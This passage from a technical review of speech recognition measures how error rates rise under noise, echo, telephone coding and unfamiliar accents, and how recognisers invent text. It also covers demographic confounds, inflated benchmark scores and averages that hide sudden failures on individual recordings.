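| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 77.3 |

The last four columns give normalised degradation, which is not in percentage points. Judging by the published figures, the normalisation doubles the added WER when the quality loss is 50. Without this normalisation, WER rises by roughly 2 percentage points for Whisper and 11 for wav2vec 2.0 under background noise, averaged over all severities.

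At the time, Canary ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, and Whisper large-v2 ranked tenth. On Speech Robust Bench's non-adversarial conditions, Whisper came first and Canary fifth. Canary was weak on echo, recordings made to sound like real rooms, and changes of speed or pitch, but it handled background noise nearly as well as Whisper. How well a recogniser handles noise is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles echo.

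### The error rate at successive noise levels

Two recent papers measure errors at enough noise levels to draw a curve, although both test unusual material. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tests Javanese and Sundanese. Its figures below are for one of the two languages and for Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, after further training on clean speech. *WhisperVC-AV* (2026) tests whispered Mandarin that a program has converted into a normal voice, with noises that include crowds, dial tones and squeaking doors. Its figures below are for an earlier conversion program used as a baseline, and they count wrong characters instead of wrong words.

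| SNR | Whispered Mandarin, character error rate | Points added | Whisper Tiny, WER | Points added | Doubling every 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.7% | – | 60.4% | – | – |
| 20 dB | 16.0% | 2.3 | 63.2% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 15 dB | 17.7% | 4.0 | 67.0% | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 dB | 23.9% | 10.2 | 72.2% | 11.8 | 10.4 |
| 5 dB | 36.4% | 22.7 | 84.0% | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| 0 dB | 53.0% | 39.3 | 101.5% | 41.0 | 41.6 |

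The starting points are almost 47 points apart, yet noise adds nearly the same number of points in both. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the languages, recognisers and units differ. The last column follows a simple rule that fits both series fairly well:

points added ≈ 2.6 × 2^((20 − SNR) / 5)

As noise increases, errors rise with no sharp threshold. They double with each step, so the early increases are small and the later ones are large. At the 10 dB limit that some researchers use to exclude noisy recordings, these systems already make 10 to 12 extra errors per hundred words or characters.

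The doubling cannot continue indefinitely. Whisper Tiny's WER reached 128.8% at −5 dB and 148.9% at −10 dB. It then fell to 121.8% at −20 dB, probably because the model inserted fewer words once the speech was almost inaudible.

For large systems, the rise should begin at lower SNRs. The rule gives an average of about 14 added points across 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB. That is close to the estimate of 11 for wav2vec 2.0 on Speech Robust Bench, but far above the estimate of 2 for Whisper large-v2. If Whisper's errors also double every 5 dB, its curve would lie about 15 dB lower, so it would gain about as many errors at 0 dB as the systems in the table gain at 15 dB. This extrapolation from averages is rough and needs checking against measurements at each level.

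The kind of error also changes as noise increases. De Oliveira and colleagues studied recordings that noise-removal programs had processed, and grouped the errors by each recording's original SNR. Most errors were substitutions, probably because the recogniser had confused similar sounds. Whisper models left out the fewest words but inserted the most at low SNRs. Such a transcript may have wrong words, rather than a gap, where the noise was.

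### WildASR: rooms, telephones and conversation

The most detailed recent test of other kinds of damage is WildASR, which Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, built from recordings of real people in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They took read sentences from a public dataset called FLEURS and spontaneous conversation from MagicData, a supplier of speech recordings. They then damaged each recording in a controlled way, which leaves the words and the speaker unchanged:

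- Reverberation times of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds.
- Simulated distances of 4, 8 and 16 metres in a fixed room.
- Telephone coding by G.711, used for landlines and internet calls, or by GSM, used for older mobile phones.
- Clipping that flattened the top 40% of amplitude values.
- Three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, inserted between stretches of speech.

The seven systems were Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Nova 2 and Scribe V1. The table shows their English word error rates (WERs), averaged over the strengths of each kind of damage. The median and range come from the separate results for each system.

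| Damage | Read speech, mean | Read speech, median | Read speech, range | Conversation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 3.6% | 2.8–6.0% | 19.9% |
| Reverberation | 9.5% | 5.1% | 4.1–31.0% | 31.9% |
| Distance | 15.8% | 6.5% | 5.1–71.0% | 26.0% |
| Telephone, G.711 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 2.9–48.3% | 20.5% |
| Telephone, GSM | 5.2% | 4.3% | 3.1–8.8% | 22.9% |
| Noise bursts | 6.7% | 5.5% | 3.1–11.3% | 87.6% |
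| Clipping | 15.6% | 8.5% | 5.6–60.4% | 30.6% |

The mean WERs for read speech don't represent a typical system well, because single outliers cause much of the increase. With distance, the mean rises from 4.1% to 15.8%, but Nova 2 scored 71.0% while the other six systems scored between 5.1% and 8.9%. Nova 2 also accounts for most of the average rise under clipping and reverberation, and Qwen2-Audio for most of the rise under G.711 telephone coding. The median WER rises most under clipping, by about 5 points, compared with about 3 for distance and less than 1 for telephone coding. Nova 2 has a successor, Nova-3, so its figures may not apply to its maker's current product.

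Conversation starts from a much higher WER than read speech and usually gains more points. Reverberation adds 12.0 points for conversation and 5.3 for read speech, although conversation's WER rises by a smaller factor, 1.6 compared with 2.3. Conversation's starting WER of 19.9% depends heavily on the recordings. The median recogniser had a WER of 9.64% on the two-person conversations that Ayllon and colleagues collected, although that test used a different set of systems.

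The noise bursts raise conversational WER to 87.6%. Ordinary masking cannot explain this, because the noise lasts between 0.6 and 2 seconds in total and falls between the stretches of speech, so it covers few if any words. The character error rates for Japanese and Korean are 138.7% and 140.5%, which are possible only if systems insert a lot of text that nobody spoke. For Chinese the rate rises only from 14.6% to 24.9%. The 87.6% is an average of seven systems, and a single system stuck repeating itself can greatly raise it, so it is a poor estimate for a typical system. Strong systems also have this problem. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 61.2% on this test across the four languages, against 3.8% on clean read speech.

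How well a system tolerates degraded audio in one language is also a poor predictor of how well it does in another. On read speech, distance raised Qwen2-Audio's character error rate by 1.0 point in Chinese and 44.3 points in Korean. On conversational speech, GSM coding raised the error rate by an average of 3.0 points in English and 28.0 in Korean. The audio was degraded in the same way for each language, so a buyer would need to test each language separately.

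### Simulated rooms and real ones

Larger models also seem to withstand echo better. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) pairs clean recordings with reverberant copies. Echo added 15.5 points to the WER of Whisper Tiny, 7.4 to Small, 5.9 to Medium and 2.3 to Large V3. The WERs on clean speech were suspiciously high, from 29.0% for Large V3 to 54.9% for Tiny, which may indicate a problem with the transcripts or the scoring. The differences between clean and reverberant speech are more reliable than the WERs themselves, because any constant fault affects both conditions.

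Error rates can rise much more in real rooms than in these simulations. AMI is a collection of meetings recorded both by microphones worn by the speakers and by microphones elsewhere in the room. In Radford and colleagues' tests, Whisper large-v2's WER was 16.9% on the close recordings and 36.4% on the distant ones, while wav2vec 2.0's was 37.0% and 67.6%. Whisper's increase of 19.5 points is about three times the average increase of 6.1 points in WildASR's tests of conversation at a simulated distance.

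The comparison is loose because the systems and conversations differ. But a microphone across a meeting room also picks up other voices, chairs and ventilation, all louder relative to the speaker than on a worn microphone. WildASR's simulation changes only the balance between direct sound and reflections, so it is useful for finding which kind of distortion a recogniser cannot handle, but less useful for predicting its WER in a real meeting.

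### Are the clean scores inflated?

All losses in this section are measured from a recogniser's score on clean audio, which for some recognisers may partly reflect quirks of the test set. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, looked for this effect in 11 open models, mainly using VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts contain many mistakes. For example, the transcripts tend to omit an opening "thank you, Mr President" that is audible in the recording.

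Lebryk and colleagues flagged a mistake in a transcript when the outputs of four independent models all differed from it in the same way. They flagged 1,113 mistakes, covering about 3% of the words, and human annotators had also marked 93% of these mistakes. A recogniser that transcribes only the audio should seldom reproduce them, but the six models with the lowest WERs, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30%. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

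To test whether the models were simply mishearing difficult passages, the researchers changed the voice or the surrounding audio. Many models stopped reproducing the mistakes in the benchmark's official transcripts when a generic synthetic voice read the correct text, but synthetic copies of the test speakers' voices still triggered them. Five models also largely stopped when eight seconds of unrelated conversation were added to the end of the original recording, even though the disputed words sounded exactly the same. This is strong evidence that these models recognise the benchmark's style and adjust their output to match.

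Two other tests support the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers silenced spoken numbers and checked whether models still wrote them. The most affected models wrote them about 40% of the time on LibriSpeech, and several models did so slightly more often on the public test sets than on new recordings of the same kind. In the second, six of the 11 models matched each dataset's spelling of "Mr" or "Mister" more often than chance would explain, though the two sound identical.

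Reproducing mistakes in the reference transcripts probably has a modest effect on WER. If 3% of the reference words are wrong and a model reproduces 18% to 30% of these mistakes, its WER is about 0.5 to 0.9 points lower than if it had transcribed those words correctly. That is enough to change the order of the leading models on VoxPopuli, where the gap between the two groups is also about a point or less, but far too little to explain losses of ten or twenty points in noise. It is unclear how the models came to reproduce these mistakes. About 40% of VoxPopuli's test speakers also appear in its public training data, but the models reproduced no more mistakes for those speakers than for the others.

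Inflated benchmark scores can also distort the measured effect of noise. When Lebryk and colleagues added noise to the parliamentary recordings, some models stopped reproducing the mistakes, while others continued under both noise and reverberation. If a model stops, part of its measured rise in WER comes from losing its advantage on the benchmark, and that part would not occur on private recordings. The noisy scores of models that continue are inflated too. Speech Robust Bench builds most of its conditions from public test sets, including LibriSpeech, so small differences between models there warrant some caution.

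## How much worse is recognition of unfamiliar accents?

An unfamiliar accent can add from about 3 to more than 25 errors per hundred words. Much of that range comes from which speakers, text and recognisers researchers choose. Large recent systems make about 3 more errors per hundred words for non-native speakers of English than for native speakers when everyone reads the same paragraph. Across 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, the gap for the worst-served accent averaged between 9 and 26 errors per hundred words, depending on the test material.

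### What an accent changes

Speakers whose first language lacks an English sound often substitute the nearest one they have, so "think" may come out as "sink" or "tink". Native speakers from different regions also pronounce the same vowel differently. A recogniser has learned to link sound patterns with written words, and an altered vowel can match the wrong word. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which one recogniser transcribed an Irish speaker's "app" as "off", and another transcribed "the salt shaker" as "the sword sheikah" when the speaker's first language was Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda.

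Accents also differ in stress and rhythm. Stress makes one syllable longer, louder or higher in pitch than its neighbours, and helps distinguish "desert" from "dessert". Many native English speakers shorten unstressed words such as "can" and "of" until the vowel almost disappears, while speakers of languages with more even syllables, such as Spanish, tend to pronounce them in full.

Speakers can also carry habits of pitch from their first language into English. In tonal languages such as Vietnamese and Mandarin, pitch distinguishes one word from another. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that the recogniser Canary-1B had a word error rate (WER) of about 10% on the English of people whose first language is tonal, compared with about 5.5% for people whose first language uses stress, as English does. The difference may not be due to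 pitch, because tonal languages also tend to differ from English in their consonants and syllables.

No single number measures how strong an accent is, because an accent changes many things at once and two speakers can be equally far from the standard in different ways. Noise has a severity scale because a tester can add the same hiss to the same recording at several strengths. Researchers can grade some ingredients of an accent, such as speed. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, played recordings at 1.5 times their normal speed, which raised the WER of CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, from 5.1% to 25.6% for an Australian speaker.

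Researchers therefore compare groups of speakers. They usually measure the accent gap, which is the WER for one accent minus the WER for a standard accent. Other differences between the groups, such as their microphones or the words they say, also affect the measured gap.

### The 2020 study of Black and White speakers

The best-known comparison of this kind, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers in the United States. The word error rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

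African American English has its own grammar as well as its own pronunciation, so the wording could have caused some of the errors. Koenecke and colleagues checked this by comparing short phrases that Black and White speakers had happened to say in the same words, and the gap was just as large. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* reports that they also kept the proportions of each gender and age group the same. Black speakers from Rochester, New York, had error rates comparable to those of White speakers, so the gap depended on how people in a particular place talk.

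The training data for these commercial systems are not public, *WILDS* notes, so a shortage of African American English in the data is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the gap.

The gap also appears in medical settings. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home. With Amazon's general transcription service, the median WER was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. The 17-point gap is close to the one found in 2020, although both groups' recordings were evidently much harder to transcribe.

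### The same paragraph in many accents

The Speech Accent Archive offers a cleaner comparison because every speaker reads the same short paragraph. Roll and Graham tested ten recognisers on the archive, and the table shows six of them, starting with the smallest Whisper model.

| Recogniser | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 3.3 |
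| Whisper Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Whisper Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Whisper Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Canary-1B | 0.8% | 4.0% | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Phi-4 | 1.1% | 5.0% | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Between Whisper Tiny and Whisper Large, accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points for non-native speakers and 2.7 for native speakers, so the gap between them shrank by more than half. Roll and Graham conclude that the disparity worsens as models improve, but this is true only of the ratio of the two groups' error rates.

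Their headline figures, a relative gap of 244% for Whisper Tiny and 504% for Whisper Medium, are less reliable than this table because they combine several collections. The native recordings are read speech, while the non-native ones also include learners taking language tests, whose speech would be harder to transcribe in any accent.

Roll and Graham found that most of the models they tested did almost equally well on native and non-native speakers in Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. They suggest that differences between the volunteers' recordings may mask the effect of accent there.

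### Sixteen systems, 2021 to 2025

Metzger and colleagues asked whether the accent gap shrinks as new recognisers come out. They tested 16, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech of October 2021 to Meta's Omnilingual of November 2025, including several versions of Whisper. To avoid material that developers had already optimised for, they chose four speech collections that none of the developers had used in their own published tests, and divided them into eight datasets:

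- The Speech Accent Archive, with 12 varieties of English.
- L2-Arctic, recordings of non-native speakers with six first languages, split into read sentences and descriptions of a picture story.
- OpenSLR83, with six accents from Britain and Ireland.
- ALLSTAR, with 22 varieties, split into sentences from *The Little Prince*, sentences from the Declaration of Human Rights, and two lists of short sentences written for hearing tests.

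The accent gap in each dataset is the difference in word error rate (WER) between the accent with the highest average WER and a standard accent, which was southern British English for OpenSLR83 and mainstream US English for the rest. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish speakers in OpenSLR83 to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

They then ranked the systems by release date and by size of gap, and correlated the two rankings. The gap narrowed significantly in only two datasets, OpenSLR83 (correlation −0.75) and the read part of L2-Arctic (−0.60). Even in L2-Arctic, the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points. In OpenSLR83, the gap widened again over the last few releases, and Omnilingual's was back at the historical average of 9.2 points.

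This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it sounds. With 16 systems, a rank correlation must be stronger than about −0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement on the other six datasets. Release order is also a poor measure of progress, because the list mixes small and large systems from eight organisations.

Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English datasets in the technical reports behind these systems, and only 12 considered a range of accents at all. A developer can therefore release a system that does worse on Korean or Irish speakers without measuring the difference.

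### Mean degradation

To capture such losses, Metzger and colleagues compared every system with each of its predecessors. Whenever the later system had the higher WER, they recorded the difference, and they averaged these differences for each accent:

degradation = WER of the later system − WER of the earlier system, counted only if positive

mean degradation = sum of the degradations / number of degradations

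Suppose five successive systems have WERs of 10%, 4%, 5%, 3% and 6% for a standard accent. In four pairs, the later system has a higher WER than the earlier one: 4% to 5%, 4% to 6%, 5% to 6% and 3% to 6%. The increases are 1, 2, 1 and 3 percentage points, which average 1.75.

| Test material | Worst-served accent | Its mean degradation | Standard accent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read sentences | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
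| L2-Arctic, picture story | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSTAR, hearing test 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSTAR, hearing test 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The worst-served accent had the higher mean degradation in every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in all but OpenSLR83 and the Speech Accent Archive. In the archive, the first version of Whisper shifted the average noticeably by doing unusually badly on standard US speakers.

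Metzger and colleagues think these results suggest that developers guard against setbacks for standard accents and overlook setbacks for minority ones. That may well be true, but mean degradation would be higher anyway for an accent that systems recognise poorly. In the example above, an accent with three times as many errors under every system would have WERs of 30%, 12%, 15%, 9% and 18%. Its mean degradation would be 5.25, also three times as high, even though the ratio of errors between the two accents never changed. A fairer test would compare relative increases in WER as well.

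The largest single setback was 65 points, on Nkore speakers in the second hearing test, between Whisper large-v2 of December 2022 and Meta's MMS of May 2023. Few users would have made that switch. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages and acknowledges in its report that Whisper does better on some standard tests. The setback is therefore little evidence of what happens when somebody upgrades, though it does show how badly a system can fail on an accent.

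Canary-Qwen is a more worrying example because people would choose it for English. It led the Open ASR Leaderboard with a WER of about 5%, but for the accents examined in two parts of ALLSTAR, its WERs were 6.7 and 10.1 points higher than those of Whisper models from 2022. It transcribed "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say".

### How much does picking the worst accent exaggerate?

Whenever researchers pick the worst of many groups, they pick up some bad luck along with any real disadvantage. The size of this effect depends on how many people represent each accent. *Responsible Benchmarking* gives a formula for the number of speakers needed in each of two groups:

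n > 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers in a group, and δ is the gap to be detected. The two constants correspond to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With a σ of 15 points, a realistic value according to the paper, detecting a 10-point gap requires about 35 speakers per group, and a 5-point gap requires about 141. Recording more sentences from each speaker helps only a little, because it doesn't reduce the differences between speakers.

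ALLSTAR has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five each. With the same σ, the average of five speakers would typically be off by 15/√5, or 6.7 points. Even if recognisers worked equally well for all 21 groups, chance would typically put the worst group about 13 points above the average. This estimate is rough because σ comes from a different kind of recording, but it suggests that part of the 26-point gap is due to chance in which speakers were recorded.

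The differences between accents are unlikely to be all accident. Vietnamese speakers came last in both L2-Arctic and the *Little Prince* recordings, which involve different people. Nkore speakers came last in both hearing tests, but the same people read both lists, so the second result adds little. The hearing-test sentences are also very short, so one error changes the WER a lot. ALLSTAR's short sentences last 1.7 seconds on average, and one wrong word in a five-word sentence gives a WER of 20%.

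Some of the standard-accent figures are weak too. L2-Arctic has no native speaker describing the picture story, so one of the researchers recorded a single sample. The Irish recordings in OpenSLR83 all come from men, while those for the other accents are evenly split between men and women.

The Speech Accent Archive shows how much these choices matter. The average gap on it is at least 9 points in Metzger and colleagues' study and only about 3 points for Whisper Large in Roll and Graham's. Metzger and colleagues chose the worst of the archive's accents and averaged over systems going back to 2021, whereas Roll and Graham averaged over all non-native speakers. Roll and Graham also cut the paragraph into pieces of about six seconds, which gives a recogniser less context. Both results can be right. A company needs the average to estimate how often its users will meet errors, and the worst case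 to find out whether any group of users will find the product unusable.

### Why WildASR's accent scores are so low

WildASR, the four-language test of recordings from real people, seems to contradict the large gaps. Its seven systems had reported WERs of 2.2% to 6.8% on accented English and 2.8% to 6.0% on undamaged read English, so the accents appear to have added almost no errors.

The choice of speakers is a more likely explanation for the low error rates than the length of the clips. Tay and colleagues took their clips from GLOBE, a large collection of accented English. The clips mix non-native accents, so one average can hide a group with a high error rate. If 10% of the speakers had a WER of 25% and the rest had 3%, the overall WER would be 5.2%. Tay and colleagues also filtered the clips for quality, which could have removed some of the hardest speech. The clips average about 3.5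 seconds, much like the L2-Arctic sentences and shorter than the *Little Prince* recordings, so short clips cannot explain the low error rates.

Speech style probably also matters. When Jin and colleagues trained Whisper further on GLOBE, its WER on spontaneous discussions of research papers did not improve, and for the large model it rose from 15.4% to 16.4%. This suggests that GLOBE's clips have little in common with accented conversation.

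*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested spontaneous speech directly, using ten hours of human-transcribed YouTube recordings for each of six accents. Whisper Large v3, also one of WildASR's seven systems, did far worse on most of these recordings.

| Accent | Lowest WER of 15 systems | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Filipino | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| Singaporean | 12.4% | 14.0% |
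| Chinese | 13.0% | 17.3% |
| Japanese | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Scottish | 23.7% | 27.2% |

The test includes no standard accent, so the table cannot show how much worse recognition is for other accents. Conversation is hard to recognise in any accent, which may explain most of the 14.0% for Singaporean speakers. The differences between accents are more informative, although topics and background noise also vary between the sets of videos. Scottish English was the hardest accent for 12 of the 15 systems, so problems with accented speech are not limited to non-native speakers.

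### African and Nepali English

The largest losses in accuracy in recent papers come from African English, but accent is only one of the causes. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) combines seven collections of speech with more than 100 African accents. The researchers work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara, a recogniser trained on African English.

| Material | Whisper Large v3 | Parakeet 0.6B v2 | Sahara V2 |
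|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2.0% | 1.7% | – |
| African English: read medical and general texts | 26.5% | 30.2% | 11.8% |
| African English: conversations | 13.5% | 11.2% | 12.0% |
| African English: read numbers | 18.1% | 22.6% | 4.3% |
| African English: read voice commands | 31.6% | 32.7% | 7.9% |
| African English: read African names | 73.1% | 65.6% | 12.4% |

Whisper's WER is more than 24 points higher on the read African texts than on LibriSpeech, but unfamiliar vocabulary evidently accounts for a large share of the errors. The African texts include clinical notes full of drug names and diagnoses, while LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks. Whisper made about half as many errors on African conversations as on the read texts, even though conversation is normally harder to recognise than reading. Within a single collection of read speech, its WER was four times as high on names as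 on numbers.

Sahara's results also suggest that accents are not the main obstacle in conversations. It did much better than its rivals on names, commands and numbers, but it was slightly behind Parakeet on conversations even though it was trained on these accents. Its scores call for some caution because Intron Health built the model and published most of the test collections.

For *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Dahal and Dahal (2026) recorded 57 people from across Nepal, who each read 21 prompts and spoke freely about one topic. Whisper Large had a word error rate of 38.2% on this dataset, compared with the 3.0% reported in its documentation for LibriSpeech. NVIDIA's Conformer Large had a rate of 38.3%, compared with 2.2% on LibriSpeech.

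Dahal and Dahal say this isn't a controlled estimate of the effect of accent. The participants recorded themselves at home on their own equipment, though listeners rated 93% of the sessions clean or only mildly noisy. Gemini produced the reference transcripts of the spontaneous speech, so any mistake it made counted against a recogniser that got the words right. Whisper Large had a WER of only 4.2% on non-native readers in the Speech Accent Archive. A ninefold difference between two groups of non-native speakers is hard to attribute to accent alone. Testing native speakers reading the same prompts on the same website would help show how much of the error is due to accent.

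### Who else differs between the groups?

Groups of speakers can also differ in age, gender and background, and these differences can create or hide a gap in accuracy. *Responsible Benchmarking* shows this with Fair-speech, a collection of spoken commands from 593 people. The raw results would surprise most speech researchers, because the WER for men was about twice that for women, and recognition was often more accurate for non-native speakers than for native ones.

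The men in Fair-speech were much more likely than the women to be Black, and recognisers made more errors on Black speakers. When the researchers compared only people who matched on every other recorded trait, the overall difference in error rate between men and women disappeared, but the difference between Black and White speakers remained. Splitting the native speakers by ethnicity also explained the odd result for non-native speakers. Black native speakers had raised the native group's average error rate, and White native speakers had the lowest error rate of any native group.

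Recording quality can also distort comparisons between groups of speakers. In Fair-speech, speakers of lower socioeconomic status were more likely to have noisy recordings, so a researcher who ignores noise could mistake the effect of a cheap microphone for the effect of a way of speaking. Removing noisy recordings avoids that mistake, but if those speakers usually use worse microphones, it also understates the errors they get in daily life.

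### Do accent and noise compound?

An accent and a noisy room might simply add their errors together, or the noise might hurt accented speech more. The second case is compounding:

compounding = accent gap in noise − accent gap in quiet

If a group's word error rate (WER) is 4 points higher than another group's in a quiet room and 10 points higher in a noisy one, compounding adds 6 points to the gap. Calculating this increase requires the WER of both groups in both conditions.

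Haq, Rudovic and colleagues at NatWest, a British bank, came close to measuring this in *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026). They recorded 90 people asking questions about their spending, such as how much they had spent at a particular shop last year, then degraded the clean recordings to make a test called CavaBench. WER averaged 6.0% on clean speech, 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line, 20.0% with other people talking, and 28.6% in a condition that simulated a poor device, audio compression and a faint voice together.

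These figures are averages over four groups of speakers: Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British. The figures for each group are in turn averages over all the conditions:

| Recogniser | Southern English | Scottish | Other British | Non-British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recordings | 11.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second pieces | 12.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
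| Cohere | 15.8% | 14.8% | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Parakeet | 16.7% | 15.5% | 18.2% | 16.2% |
| Whisper Turbo | 18.2% | 16.1% | 17.8% | 14.9% |

The paper does not break its results down by accent and condition together, so nobody can calculate from them how much the two effects compound. The table makes strong compounding look unlikely for most of these systems. Apart from Qwen3-ASR on one-second pieces, the best and worst groups were only 1.5 to 3.3 points apart for every recogniser, even though the averages include the hardest conditions. A large accent gap in those conditions should have pushed the groups further apart, unless an opposite gap elsewhere cancelled it out.

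Southern English speakers, whose accent is closest to the British standard, had no advantage, and Whisper Turbo did worst on them. With 20 to 26 speakers per group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The same Qwen3-ASR model had a WER of 24.3% on the Scottish YouTube videos, more than twice its 11.4% on CavaBench. People reading short prompts about their bank accounts may speak more carefully than they do in conversation, so the benchmark may understate the difficulty of regional accents.

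PAREDA gives figures for accent and noise together, but with only one speaker per accent. Added white noise raised Whisper's WER by 4.3 points for the Australian speaker, 5.1 for the Indian speaker and 6.1 for the Chinese speaker. For CrisperWhisper, the increases were 5.8, 5.4 and 23.3 points. The 23.3-point increase could be due to accent and noise severely compounding each other, or equally to a peculiarity of one person's voice or of a few recordings.

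The clearest accent gap in CavaBench appeared when Haq and colleagues fed Qwen3-ASR audio in one-second pieces to imitate live transcription. With whole recordings, the model had handled Scottish speakers about as well as the others. With one-second pieces, its WER rose by 10.8 points for Scottish speakers and by 1.1 to 2.6 points for the other three groups. These averages don't show whether all of the roughly 23 Scottish speakers got somewhat worse transcripts or whether a few recordings failed completely.

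## Does a gradual average hide sudden failures?

In speech recognition, a gradual average often hides sudden failures. The average word error rate rises just as smoothly whether a growing minority of recordings fail completely or every recording gets slightly worse. Many recognisers are prone to complete failures because they can output fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Image classifiers can also fail abruptly, and some lose 30 percentage points of accuracy after one small increase in noise.

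Imagine two recognisers tested on the same 100 recordings, all of equal length, at five noise levels. Recogniser A makes a few more errors in every recording as the noise grows. Recogniser B holds each recording at a WER of 4% until the noise becomes too strong for that recording, and then its WER jumps to 84%. If five more recordings fail at each level, the two averages are identical:

| Noise level | Average WER, A and B | B's failed recordings | 90th percentile, A | 90th percentile, B |
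|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 5 | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | 12% | 10 | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | 16% | 15 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 20 | 20% | 84% |

The 90th percentile is the WER that 90 of the 100 recordings do not exceed. At level 5, A's user has to correct every transcript, while B's user gets 80 good transcripts and 20 useless ones.

A classifier's label for a picture is either right or wrong, so its failure on any one picture is always sudden, and an accuracy curve is in effect a count of failure points like those in CNS-Bench. A transcript can get worse by degrees, so only measurements on individual recordings can show whether a recogniser behaves like A or B.

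### The 90th-percentile elbow

Tay and colleagues made such measurements for WildASR by adding increasing amounts of echo to recordings of sentences read aloud in English and Chinese, then transcribing them with Qwen2-Audio. The average error rate rose gradually, but the 90th percentile rose faster and the spread between recordings widened. Qwen2-Audio therefore behaved more like B than the average suggested.

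The "P90 elbow" is the level of distortion at which the 90th percentile starts to climb faster. It is found with a standard method for locating bends in curves. A developer could set a voice assistant not to transcribe audio distorted beyond that level.

The elbow can appear too late for some uses. Recogniser B's 90th percentile is still 4% when ten of its 100 recordings have failed, so an emergency call centre would need to track a higher percentile. Where the elbow appears can also depend on which levels the tester tries. If errors double with every step, the curve has no natural bend, and the apparent bend moves when the tester extends the range. The published example covers only one recogniser and one kind of damage.

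### How a recogniser comes to invent text

Whisper and many other recognisers write a transcript one piece at a time. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the first three words, the probability of a transcript is:

P(transcript | sound) = P(w₁ | sound) × P(w₂ | w₁, sound) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, sound) × …

The recogniser chooses every word after the first using both the sound and the words it has already written. In clear speech, the sound usually determines the word. When the sound is faint or missing, many words fit it about equally well, and the recogniser relies on what usually came next in its training transcripts. The resulting text reads well even if it has nothing to do with the recording.

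An invented word becomes part of the context for the next one, which is why *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes word-by-word generation as amplifying the problem. The same process can produce loops, because a phrase that has appeared twice becomes more likely to appear again.

The training data influence which phrases a speech recogniser invents. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) collected Whisper's most common hallucinations, including "Thank you for watching", which probably comes from the captions of online videos.

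WER passes 100% when the invented text is longer than what the speaker said. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, give an example from a legal recording. The speaker said "it can't be done", and Meta's SeamlessM4T transcribed this as "I'm going to start with the first one". With the contractions written out, the reference has five words and the transcript nine, none of them correct. That makes five substitutions and four insertions, so the WER is 9/5, or 180%.

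A speech recogniser can invent a short phrase without producing an unusual word error rate (WER). When someone said "ripped ocean jumper", Whisper large-v3 wrote "Thank you", which has a WER of 100%. An empty transcript would have had the same WER, but a reader would notice that words were missing.

### Whisper's inventions in 2023

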